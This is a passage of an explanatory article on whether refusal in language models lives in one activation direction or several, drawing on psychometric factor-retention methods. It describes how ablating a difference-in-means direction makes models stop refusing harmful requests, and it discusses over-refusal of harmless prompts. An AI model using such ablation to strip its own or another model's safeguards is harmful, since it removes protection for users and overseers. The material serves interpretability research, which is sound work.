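# How many dimensions refusal has in a language model, and whether they can be named

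## What does it mean to say that refusal has a number of dimensions?

Refusal is when an AI language model declines a request instead of answering it. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. This training is also known to cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, want to find the internal states behind refusal. Since 2024, many of them have looked for refusal as one direction, or a handful of directions, in the space of numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt.

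Anyone searching for refusal directions has to decide how many to keep, and then what each one means, if anything. Psychologists who analyse mental tests have worked on the same two problems for about a century in factor analysis, and much of their mathematics applies here. But we need to define "the dimension of refusal" before that mathematics can help, because the phrase can refer to at least four different quantities.

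### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information through a running activation called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial representation and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it. For each token, the residual stream has 1,536 numbers, or coordinates, in a small model such as Qwen2.5 1.5B and 5,120 in the 14B version.

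Three coordinates are enough to show the geometry. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 4, 2) and (3, 6, 0), and two harmless prompts give (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The harmful mean is (4, 5, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives a vector of length one, r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A vector of length one is a direction, and this particular one is the difference-in-means direction:

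$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The projection of an activation x on r, written r·x, measures how strongly the direction r is present in x. We calculate it by multiplying x and r coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. The projections are 6.2 and 6.6 for the harmful prompts, and 2.0 and 0.8 for the harmless ones.

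So far r only describes the activations. Two interventions test whether it has anything to do with what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

With α = 5 the harmless activation (2, 1, 0) becomes (5, 5, 0), and its projection rises from 2 to 7. If the model now refuses, the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction:

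$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r$$

Ablating r changes the harmful activation (5, 4, 2) to (1.28, −0.96, 2), whose projection on r is zero. If the model then stops refusing, the behaviour depended on that component. Ablation sets the projection to zero for every prompt, but the harmless prompts in the example average 1.4, so an ablated harmful activation is not quite the same as a harmless one.

Several directions together generate a subspace. For example, r and a second direction, s = (0, 0, 1), generate the plane of all combinations ar + bs. Its dimension is 2 because no single direction generates it. Ablating the plane means removing the components along both r and s. Infinitely many other pairs of directions generate the same plane, including (r + s)/√2 and (r − s)/√2.

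### The single-direction finding of 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tools to 13 open-source chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they found one difference-in-means direction that passed both tests. Ablating the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Ablation did little other damage. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, note an exception on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In their own measurements, ablation lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8.

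The claim that a single direction "mediates" refusal is causal. It means that each model tested has a one-dimensional subspace through which refusal can be switched off and on. The experiments don't show that this subspace is the only one with that property, just as a main breaker's ability to darken a whole house doesn't show that the house has only one circuit. They also don't show that the direction represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues left its meaning open and said it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". They described their result as an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for models they had not tested.

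Since 2025, several groups have disputed the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones, which are sets of directions in which every direction controls refusal by itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports different directions for different kinds of refusal.

### The common factor model

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, starts from a table. Each row is a person, each column is a test or a test item, and the columns correlate: people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another. The common factor model explains the correlations by a small number of unobserved variables, the factors:

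$$x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon$$

Here x is one person's list of scores, f is that person's values on the factors, and ε is noise that affects each test separately. The matrix Λ holds the loadings, the weights with which each factor enters each test. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the model implies that the covariance matrix of the scores is

$$C = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

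where Ψ is the covariance of the noise and has zeros off the diagonal. All the correlation between tests has to come from the loadings.

Suppose three standardised tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on a single factor. The factor model then predicts correlations of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so a single unobserved number accounts for all three correlations. The factor explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the first test but only 0.5² = 25% in the third. Psychometricians call this share the communality. *Assessing educational poverty*, which applies factor analysis to youth opportunities, defines it with any number of factors as the sum of a measurement's squared loadings.

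An analyst who fits a factor model must choose the number of factors and their axes. Adding a factor never makes the best fit worse, so fit alone can't determine how many to keep, and psychometricians have devised a range of criteria for deciding. The analyst can rotate the factors within the subspace they span without changing the predicted covariance. The analyst can also let the factors correlate, which turns what *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) calls the orthogonal factor model into the oblique one. Psychologists name a factor after the tests that load on it, and rotation changes the loadings, so the choice of axes affects the names.

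The same factor model can be applied to a language model, with prompts in place of test-takers and activation coordinates in place of test items. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits collections of factor models, each covering its own region of activation space, to 100 million activations that two open models produced on ordinary text. Both of the psychologists' choices arise here too. The paper fixes the number of factors at ten per region as a practical compromise, and it points out that the data identify the subspace, while the individual axes depend on a convention for rotation.

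The parallel does break in places, mostly to the advantage of the person studying the model. Nobody can look up a person's verbal ability. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, a 2026 paper, shows that the problem goes deeper than measurement error, because infinitely many different sets of factor values satisfy the model for the same observed scores. An activation, by contrast, is there in full, and anyone with access to the model can compute its projection on a direction exactly. (The advantage belongs to projections. Someone who fits a factor model to activations still has to estimate the factors.)

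Studies of refusal often use far fewer prompts than an activation has coordinates: a few hundred prompts against thousands of coordinates. A psychological test, by contrast, may have a few dozen items and many more test-takers. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, built their subspaces from 200 contrasting examples. Two hundred points can vary along at most 199 dimensions around their mean, regardless of how many dimensions the model uses.

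The coordinates are also harder to interpret than test items such as vocabulary questions, whose wording a psychologist can read. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect coordinate number 1,207 to mean anything by itself. Names have to come from the rows of the table instead. Shafran and colleagues, for instance, took the twelve text passages with the highest values on an axis and the twelve with the lowest, and labelled what varied.

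The biggest difference from psychometrics is that researchers can check a proposed factor in a language model by using steering or ablation to change it, at least roughly, and measuring the effect. Psychologists have never had this kind of check, since they cannot add two units of verbal ability to a test-taker and see how the scores change.

### Four quantities that share a name

The simplest count measures how widely the activations of refused prompts spread. It uses their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance each one explains. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the components needed to reach 80% of the variance and reports that over-refusals need substantially more of them than refusals of harmful requests. This number depends on the prompts as well as on refusal, because any difference in topic, length or wording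 that affects the activations can add to the spread.

Another way to count dimensions is to count the directions that must be removed before a classifier can no longer predict whether the model will refuse. For a yes/no label and a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, that number is one by arithmetic. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, on any convex measure of error, exactly when the classes have equal means. In the three-coordinate example, ablating r makes the means equal by moving both the harmful mean, (4, 5, 1), and the harmless mean to (0.16, −0.12, 1). One direction would be enough for any yes/no label whose classes differ in their means, so finding that it is enough for refusal reveals very little about refusal.

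Researchers often get larger numbers with another method. They train a classifier, erase the direction it uses, train a new one on what is left, and count the rounds until the classifiers fail. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this count depends on the choice of coordinates. Take a concept S and an unrelated variable N. If the activation is (S, N), erasing one direction removes S. Now let the activation be (S + N, N), which holds the same information. The classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to recover S, so it uses the direction (1, −1). Erasing that direction leaves the sum of the two coordinates, S + 2N, which still carries S, so the procedure goes to a second round. The difference in means points along (1, 0), and erasing that would have left only N. In the paper's simulations with large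 samples, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with the original coordinates, and it went at least two rounds in all 20 runs with each mixture tested. Jin and colleagues distinguish five quantities that are treated as the dimension of a concept, most of them variants of this predictive meaning.

The 2024 finding was about control. Wang and colleagues define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the size of the smallest subspace that reliably controls it. Adding directions from the subspace must induce the behaviour, and ablating the subspace must suppress it. Control must also improve as the subspace grows to that size and level off beyond it. A behaviour can be one-dimensional in this sense even if several different directions control it equally well.

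The fourth quantity is the number of separate mechanisms, meaning distinct computations that each contribute to refusal, and it is the hardest to measure. Counting perpendicular directions is not enough, because their effects may not be independent. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions and found that the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Separate effects on the output are not conclusive either. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes one direction that brings out content-safety language and another that brings out more evasive deflection, but acknowledges that the two could come from two independent refusal circuits or only from two classifiers further upstream. Part of the mechanism may also lie outside the activations when the model answers. In reasoning models, which write out a chain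 of thought before they reply, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that refusal depends on both the residual stream and the written reasoning.

A hypothetical model shows how much these counts can differ. Its activations have three coordinates, and it has three detectors. One detector responds to requests about weapons and another to requests about poisons, and both write to the first coordinate. The third detector responds to privacy violations and writes to the second coordinate. The third coordinate tracks prompt length. The model refuses whenever the first or second coordinate passes a threshold. Its activations spread over three dimensions, but removing one direction, the difference in means, is enough to make a linear classifier fail. Raising the first coordinate is enough to induce refusal, but reliably suppressing refusal requires removing both the first and second coordinates,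 because ablating the direction halfway between them only halves each signal.

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions clearly differ. But steering a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, as if all 11 controlled the same thing.

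## How does psychometrics decide how many factors to keep?

Psychometricians use rules called retention criteria to decide when to stop adding factors. Auerswald (2017), in *Generating Non-normal Distributions*, explains that keeping too few factors puts errors into the loadings of every test. Keeping too many does less damage on average, although it can split a real factor into two.

### Six tests of two abilities

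Take six standardised tests. Three have loadings of 0.7 on a verbal factor, the other three have loadings of 0.7 on a numerical factor, and the two factors have a correlation of φ. Two tests of the same ability then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and two tests of different abilities correlate at 0.49φ. If Φ is the correlation matrix of the factors, the correlation matrix of the tests is

$$R = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

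Most retention criteria start from the eigenvalues of R. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the scores along one principal component, and the six of them add up to 6 because each standardised test has variance 1. In this example, the first component weights all six tests equally, and the second is the contrast between the verbal tests and the numerical ones. The other four are contrasts between tests of the same ability. A general formula in Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, gives their sizes:

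$$\lambda_1 = 1.98 + 1.47\varphi, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1.98 - 1.47\varphi, \qquad \lambda_3 = \dots = \lambda_6 = 0.51$$

With a factor correlation of 0.3, the eigenvalues are 2.42, 1.54 and four equal to 0.51. With a correlation of 0.8, they are 3.16, 0.80 and four of 0.51. Two factors generated the scores in both cases, so a good rule should keep two.

### Rules that look at eigenvalues

Kaiser's rule, from 1960, keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is greater than 1. The idea is that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single test. If the tests were all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue in the population would be exactly 1.

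In the example, Kaiser's rule keeps two factors when they correlate at 0.3 but only one when they correlate at 0.8. The switch happens at a correlation of φ = 2/3. With J tests per factor, it happens at φ = 1 − 1/J, whatever the loadings, so with ten tests per factor the rule would keep both factors up to a correlation of 0.9.

On real samples the rule tends to err in the other direction. Uncorrelated tests still correlate a little by chance, which pushes about half of the sample eigenvalues above 1. Random matrix theory gives the range over which they spread, for p tests and N people, as approximately

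$$\left(1 - \sqrt{p/N}\right)^2 \ \text{ to } \ \left(1 + \sqrt{p/N}\right)^2$$

For six uncorrelated tests and 100 people, that range is 0.57 to 1.55. Auerswald cites a simulation in which Kaiser's rule kept, on average, over seven factors too many. The rule is still the default in several statistics programs, including SPSS. In slides presented to the Psychometric Society (2016), Jack McArdle quoted Bill Revelle as saying that no rule for the number of factors is best, but Kaiser's is the worst.

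Cattell's scree test, from 1966, uses a plot instead of a fixed threshold. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for an elbow, where a steep drop changes to a gentle slope. In Auerswald's description, the test keeps every factor before the sharpest drop. That gives two factors at a correlation of 0.3 but only one at 0.8, because the drop from 3.16 to 0.80 is much bigger than the one from 0.80 to 0.51. The British Psychological Society's *Finding the magic number* says the test keeps the factors above the near-straight line on the right of the plot. This version keeps two factors at a correlation of 0.8, because the second eigenvalue, 0.80, lies above a line at 0.51.

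Real plots are harder to read because sampling error tilts the flat part. Braeken and van Assen simulated samples of 100 people taking eight tests that measured two uncorrelated factors. The last six eigenvalues were all 0.36 in the population, but in the samples they averaged 0.51, 0.43, 0.37, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.23.

*A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) proposed parallel analysis, which accounts for sampling error by comparing the observed eigenvalues with those of random data. The analyst generates many data sets with the same number of people and tests as the real one, but from a population in which the tests are uncorrelated. The analyst then averages the largest eigenvalue across these data sets, does the same for the second largest, and so on. Starting with the largest, the rule keeps factors until an observed eigenvalue no longer exceeds the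 random average of the same rank. In one of Auerswald's simulated samples, with five true factors, 40 tests and 100 people, parallel analysis kept five factors, Kaiser's rule kept 14, and the scree plot suggested either one or three.

Even so, parallel analysis keeps only one factor in the six-test example when the correlation is 0.8, because the second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.80 in the observed data and above 1 on average in random data. Testing more people doesn't help, because the random value falls only towards 1 and the observed value stays near 0.80.

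The comparison is biased against every factor after the first. The strong first factor accounts for 3.16 of the six units of variance, which leaves an average of 0.57 for each of the other five eigenvalues. The random data contain no such factor, so more variance is left for their later eigenvalues. Revised parallel analysis, which Green and colleagues implemented in 2012, therefore tests the second factor against simulated data that already contain one factor, the third against data that contain two, and so on.

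Braeken and van Assen's empirical Kaiser criterion makes a similar correction without simulation. It takes the upper limit for uncorrelated data and scales it down by the share of variance that earlier factors have left, but the resulting reference value can't fall below 1. With 500 people, the scaled limit for the second factor in the example is 0.57 × 1.23 = 0.70. The factor's eigenvalue of 0.80 exceeds that limit but not the floor of 1, so the criterion keeps only one factor. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package that applies retention criteria to language-model embeddings of questionnaire items, reports that the criterion with this floor agreed with Kaiser's rule on all three matrices it analysed.

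### The second factor is still in the matrix

The second factor leaves a clear trace in the correlations, even at φ = 0.8. To see it, replace each 1 on the diagonal of R with the test's communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain, which is 0.7² = 0.49. This takes out Ψ, the noise specific to each test, and leaves what is called the reduced matrix. Every verbal test now has the row

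(0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.392, 0.392, 0.392)

and every numerical test has the row

(0.392, 0.392, 0.392, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49).

The matrix contains only these two rows, and neither is a multiple of the other, so its rank is two. Its eigenvalues are 2.65, 0.29 and four zeros. At a correlation of 0.3 they are 1.91, 1.03 and four zeros. The second factor is hidden in the full matrix because 0.51 of specific variance is added to every eigenvalue and because the threshold of 1 is not adjusted for how little variance the second factor has left to explain.

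Some versions of parallel analysis use the reduced matrix. *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* (Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone, 2013) counts the two versions as separate methods. The communalities aren't known before the model is fitted, so they have to be estimated. A common estimate is the share of each test's variance that the other five tests predict, which is 0.36 in the example instead of the true 0.49. The eigenvalues are then 2.52, 0.17 and four of −0.13. The second is still positive, and the random benchmark shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so with enough people this version keeps both factors.

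However, Auerswald found that parallel analysis on the full matrix was right more often across a wide range of conditions. Crawford and colleagues, whom Auerswald cites, had earlier found the same except when factors were moderately or highly correlated.

### Rules that look at what is left over

Wayne Velicer proposed the minimum average partial test in 1976. The analyst removes the principal components one at a time and, after each removal, averages the squared correlations that remain between the tests. The number of components removed when this average is lowest is the number to keep.

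When the factors correlate at 0.3, the average is 0.109 before any component is removed, 0.119 after one is removed and 0.100 after two. Removing a third raises it to at least 0.2, so the test keeps two components, but by a small margin. When the factors correlate at 0.8, the averages are 0.188, 0.050 and 0.100, so the test keeps one component. The average rises from 0.050 to 0.100 because there are so few tests. Removing both components leaves only each verbal test's deviation from the average of the three verbal tests. These three deviations must sum to zero, so they correlate at −0.5. With ten tests per factor, the forced correlation would be only −0.11, and the test would keep both factors.

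Likelihood methods fit a factor model and measure how far its predicted correlations are from the observed ones. Six tests have 15 correlations between them. A one-factor model predicts these with six loadings, leaving nine degrees of freedom, and a two-factor model leaves four. A three-factor model leaves none, so it can't be tested. The likelihood ratio test multiplies the model's misfit by roughly the number of people tested and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. The analyst starts with one factor and adds more until the test no longer rejects the model.

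When the two factors correlate at 0.8, the best-fitting one-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.43 for every pair of tests, while the true values are 0.49 for pairs that share a factor and 0.39 for pairs that don't. Its misfit on the maximum likelihood scale is about 0.09. With 100 people, the expected test statistic is about 18 and the 5% threshold is 16.9, so the likelihood test detects the second factor about half the time. With 500 people, the expected statistic is 54 and the likelihood test almost always detects it. The likelihood test can therefore find a factor that parallel analysis on the full matrix would miss with any number of people.

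Information criteria add a charge for complexity. They take the form

$$-2\log L + a\,q$$

where L is the likelihood, q is the number of free parameters and a is the price of each one. The analyst keeps the number of factors with the lowest total. Akaike's criterion (AIC) sets a at 2, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) sets it at the logarithm of the sample size. In the example the second factor costs five extra parameters, so AIC charges 10 for it. BIC charges 23 with 100 people and 31 with 500. The second factor improves the first term by about 14 on average with 100 people and by about 50 with 500. AIC would therefore typically keep two factors at both sample sizes, whereas BIC would keep one at 100 people and two at 500, with the switch at around 250.

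Comparison data, the method of Ruscio and Roche (2012), first builds an artificial one-factor population that matches the observed correlations as closely as possible. It draws many samples from this population and checks how well their eigenvalues match the observed ones. Then it does the same with two factors, then three, until another factor brings no significant improvement. For the six tests at a correlation of 0.8, a one-factor population has one eigenvalue of 3.16 and five of 0.57, so it doesn't reproduce the second observed eigenvalue, 0.80. A two-factor population does, so with a large enough sample the method should keep two factors.

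The Hull method, which Lorenzo-Seva and colleagues introduced in 2011, looks for an elbow in a plot of model fit against the number of parameters. Analysts usually extend the plot to one factor more than parallel analysis suggests, and the method can't normally choose the last point. In the example, this means one factor is the only possible answer.

### Harmfulness and refusal as correlated factors

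So any rule that relies on the size of the full matrix's eigenvalues tends to merge strongly correlated factors. This matters for refusal because refusal training makes harmfulness and refusal strongly correlated in an ordinary set of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. The correlation between being harmful and being refused is then 0.8.

If the model refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one, the correlation between harmfulness and refusal would be 1. The reduced matrix would then have 0.49 in every cell, so its rank would be one, and no retention criterion could recover a second factor from it, however large the sample. Only harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses can separate harmfulness from refusal, and a researcher can collect more of both. If the model refused 60 of the 100 harmful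 prompts and 40 of the 100 harmless ones, the correlation would drop to 0.2.

An activation has thousands of coordinates rather than three per factor, so the second eigenvalue would be far above Kaiser's threshold even if the correlation φ between factors were 0.8. But if the loadings were all equal, it would still be only about a ninth of the first, because the ratio of the second to the first approaches (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) as the number of coordinates grows. Differences in topic or length between prompts could easily produce eigenvalues larger than the second.

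### How often the rules are right

Real test scores can't show which rule is best, because nobody knows the true number of factors behind them. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* made this argument in 1969, and psychometricians have compared rules on artificial data ever since.

One of the largest comparisons is in Auerswald's thesis, and Auerswald and Morten Moshagen published it as an article in 2019. They simulated one, three or five factors with correlations of 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and 4, 8 or 12 tests per factor. They also varied the number of people from 100 to 1,000, the size of the loadings and the shape of the distributions. This gave 648 conditions, with 500 data sets in each. They left out Kaiser's rule and the scree test because earlier studies had found them worse than parallel analysis. The table shows the percentage of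 data sets in which each rule found the right number of factors. Parallel analysis here means the version that uses the full matrix and average random eigenvalues.

| Condition | Parallel analysis | Hull | Empirical Kaiser | Comparison data | Revised parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 92 | 86 | 85 | 78 | 77 |
| Factor correlation 0 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 79 | 78 |
| Factor correlation 0.25 | 95 | 88 | 84 | 80 | 70 |
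| Factor correlation 0.5 | 75 | 55 | 54 | 71 | 60 |
| 4 tests per factor | 85 | 76 | 71 | 64 | 50 |
| 12 tests per factor | 97 | 93 | 94 | 88 | 91 |
| 100 people | 81 | 71 | 67 | 61 | 71 |
| 1,000 people | 99 | 97 | 97 | 87 | 82 |

Parallel analysis does best in every row, even though it failed on the six tests. That failure occurred only with a correlation above 0.5, the highest in the study. Auerswald left out very high correlations, arguing that the choice then depends mainly on theory rather than statistics. This omission makes the study less useful for deciding whether harmfulness and refusal are separate factors.

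Even at 0.5, the result depends on the amount of data. With at least eight tests per factor, parallel analysis was right more than 99% of the time when there were at least 500 people, and 75% of the time when there were 200 or fewer. When correlated factors had only four tests each, comparison data did best, finding the right number in 86% of cases with at least 500 people.

No rule worked well when the factors were correlated, the tests were few and the sample was small. Braeken and van Assen had worked out when their empirical Kaiser criterion should succeed, based on the reliability of the tests, the sample size and the correlation between factors. When these conditions weren't met, their criterion was right only 17% of the time, and parallel analysis, the best of the five rules, was right 52% of the time. At a factor correlation of 0.5, most errors came from keeping too few factors. The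 Hull method missed about one and a half factors on average.

Parallel analysis and the Hull method gave the same number of factors in 87% of the data sets, and that number was right 98% of the time. When they disagreed, parallel analysis was right in 54% of cases and Hull in 5%. The two rules can also agree on the wrong number, as they do on the six tests at 0.8, where both keep one factor.

How the methods rank depends on which conditions researchers simulate. Ruscio and Roche reported that the comparison data method beat every other method they tried, including parallel analysis, but they deliberately chose conditions that are hard for parallel analysis. Their single-factor models, for instance, had an average loading of only 0.225, compared with 0.5 or 0.65 in Auerswald's.

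More recent work hasn't found a method that works best in all conditions either. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2025) reviews the simulation studies, gives guidance on when to use each method, and urges more caution with overly simple heuristics. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026) compares 15 methods and describes choosing the number of factors as still challenging, especially in large factor models.

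### Whether there is a true number to find

All these hit rates make sense only if there is a correct number of factors. In a simulation there is, because the researcher sets it. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, doubt that real data have one. They cite MacCallum, Browne and Cai, who observe that tests rarely depend on factors in a strictly linear way and that loadings are rarely the same for everyone. If so, every factor model is somewhat wrong, however many factors it has. Raymond Cattell thought that the correct number was larger than the number of tests, and that analysts should instead ask how many factors are worth keeping.

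Psychometricians call this kind of wrongness model error, and it is a particular problem for the likelihood ratio test. Suppose the two-factor model of the six tests is very slightly off, with a misfit of 0.01. With 100 people, the expected test statistic is about 5, well below the threshold of 9.5, so the model usually passes. With 3,000 people, it is about 34, so the model fails and the analyst adds a third factor, even though the abilities have not changed.

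Preacher and colleagues split a fitted model's error into two parts. The discrepancy due to approximation is how far the model would be from the truth even with unlimited data, and adding factors reduces it. The discrepancy due to estimation comes from having a limited sample, and adding factors increases it because the same data must determine more loadings. An analyst should minimise the first part to get the model closest to the process that produced the data, or the sum of both parts to get a model that predicts new samples. The number of factors that minimises the sum depends on the sample size.

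For the first aim, Preacher and colleagues recommend the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is the square root of the misfit per degree of freedom, corrected for sampling error. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as a close fit. The one-factor model of the six tests at a correlation of 0.8 has a population RMSEA of √(0.09/9) = 0.10, so by this criterion it would need a second factor. For the second aim, prediction, they recommend information criteria.

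They tested this on simulated data in which the main factors explained 60% of the variance and many minor factors made every model slightly wrong. With 100 people, AIC was good at finding the number of main factors, but with larger samples it kept far too many. A stricter version of the RMSEA rule, which adds factors only while the lower end of the confidence interval is above 0.05, did well at every sample size.

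In a second simulation, they fitted models to one sample and measured how well those models, with all loadings fixed, predicted another sample from the same population. With samples of 100 people, the model that predicted best usually had as many factors as there were main factors. In larger samples the best number was higher, sometimes by a lot, because there was enough information to estimate minor factors as well. AIC tracked this rising number best. The extra factors it kept, which had counted as mistakes in the first simulation, improved prediction in this one.

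Both positions have some merit. If the number of factors rises whenever someone tests more people, it is strange to treat that number as a property of a mind. But Auerswald's data fitted a factor model exactly, with no minor factors, so the 92% hit rate for parallel analysis applies to a situation that Preacher and colleagues think almost never occurs.

Researchers can make the estimation error very small in a language model, because the weights are the same for every prompt and they can run as many prompts as they can write or generate. But the minor factors would remain, and more of them would replicate with a larger set of prompts. If researchers counted the dimensions of refusal by how well they predict new activations, they could expect the count to rise with the number of prompts.

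## How many dimensions do the activations alone suggest?

Interpretability researchers tend to count dimensions with simpler methods than psychometricians do. They run a set of prompts through a model, compute the principal components of the activations and summarise how the variance spreads across them. This requires no labels, interventions or factor model, but the result depends heavily on which prompts they use, how many they use and how large individual coordinates are.

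### Two summaries of the variance

One common count is the number of components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, often 80%. The participation ratio avoids the arbitrary threshold. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, it is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Ten equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 10, and one eigenvalue much larger than the rest gives a ratio close to 1. Cases in between give an "effective" number of dimensions that is usually not a whole number.

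The participation ratio does not count factors, as the six tests of verbal and numerical ability show. When the two factors correlate at 0.3, the eigenvalues are 2.42, 1.54 and four of 0.51. They add up to 6 and their squares add up to 9.27, so the ratio is 36/9.27 = 3.9. At a correlation of 0.8 the squares add up to 11.65 and the ratio is 3.1, although there are still two factors. The noise specific to each test pushes the ratio up. Without that noise the ratios would be 1.8 and 1.2, which is too low, because correlated factors produce one large component and one small one. The 80% rule also gives the wrong number, four at either correlation, while a 60% rule would give two and a 90% rule five.

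A further problem with activations is that in many language models a few coordinates take far larger values than the rest. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that one coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B and one for 32% in Llama 3.1 8B. The participation ratios were 1.0 and 1.5, as if the activations lay almost on a line. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, the ratios rose to 39 and 89. Psychometricians rarely have this problem because they usually standardise their tests first.

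A concentrated spectrum is also normal for language models, whatever the prompts are about. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pooled activations from every layer of six models while they learned tasks from examples in the prompt. The activations had roughly 5,000 coordinates, but thirty components explained 40 to 90% of the variance. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports that two components often explain most of the variance in a refusal subspace in Llama, and that the variance is spread over more components in parts of Mistral. Without a comparison to other behaviours, it is hard to know how much of that concentration is specific to refusal.

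### Two hundred prompts and 4,096 coordinates

Suppose the activations had no structure at all, only 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with a variance of 1 each. Every eigenvalue in the population would be 1, and the participation ratio would be 4,096. A sample of 200 prompts looks completely different. It varies along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 3,897 of the sample eigenvalues are zero and the others have to absorb all the variance. According to random matrix theory, those others lie roughly between

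$$\left(\sqrt{4096/200} - 1\right)^2 \approx 12 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\sqrt{4096/200} + 1\right)^2 \approx 31$$

Kaiser's rule would keep all 199 components. The participation ratio of the sample would be about 190, and reaching 80% of the variance would take about 145 components. The number of prompts determines all three figures, so they would change if the researcher collected more. Real directions are also easy to miss in a sample this small, because a direction produces an eigenvalue above the noise range only if its variance is more than about 5.5 times that of the noise.

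Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that small samples bias the participation ratio heavily, and they propose a corrected estimator. On brain recordings and on a language model's activations, the corrected estimate did not depend on the sample size. For roughly normal data and n prompts, the size of the bias is approximately

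$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{PR} + \frac{1}{n}$$

With 200 prompts, the estimate would be about 14 for a true ratio of 15, which is a negligible error, but only about 143 for a true ratio of 500.

Counting dimensions therefore requires a null, which is comparable data without the structure, such as the simulated data in Horn's parallel analysis. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes a popular version from 1992 that shuffles the real data instead. The analyst permutes each column of the table separately, which preserves each coordinate's values but breaks its correlations with the others. After many shuffles, the analyst keeps the components whose variance exceeds the median or 95th percentile of the variances from the shuffled data.

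Like Horn's original version, this one is biased against components that come after a large one. Suppose a difference in topic adds as much variance as all the noise together, spread evenly over the coordinates. The variance of each column then doubles from 1 to 2, and shuffling doesn't change it, so the upper limit of the null rises from 31 to 61. A refusal component with an eigenvalue of 45 would fail the test, although noise alone would almost never produce one that large. Deflated versions of parallel analysis deal with this by removing each large component before testing the next.

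As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied parallel analysis to refusal activations, with either simulated or shuffled data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied it to the scores of nine AI models on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would have kept it as a second factor, but the 95th percentile in shuffled scores was 1.92, so parallel analysis kept only one factor.

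### Over-refusal in Llama

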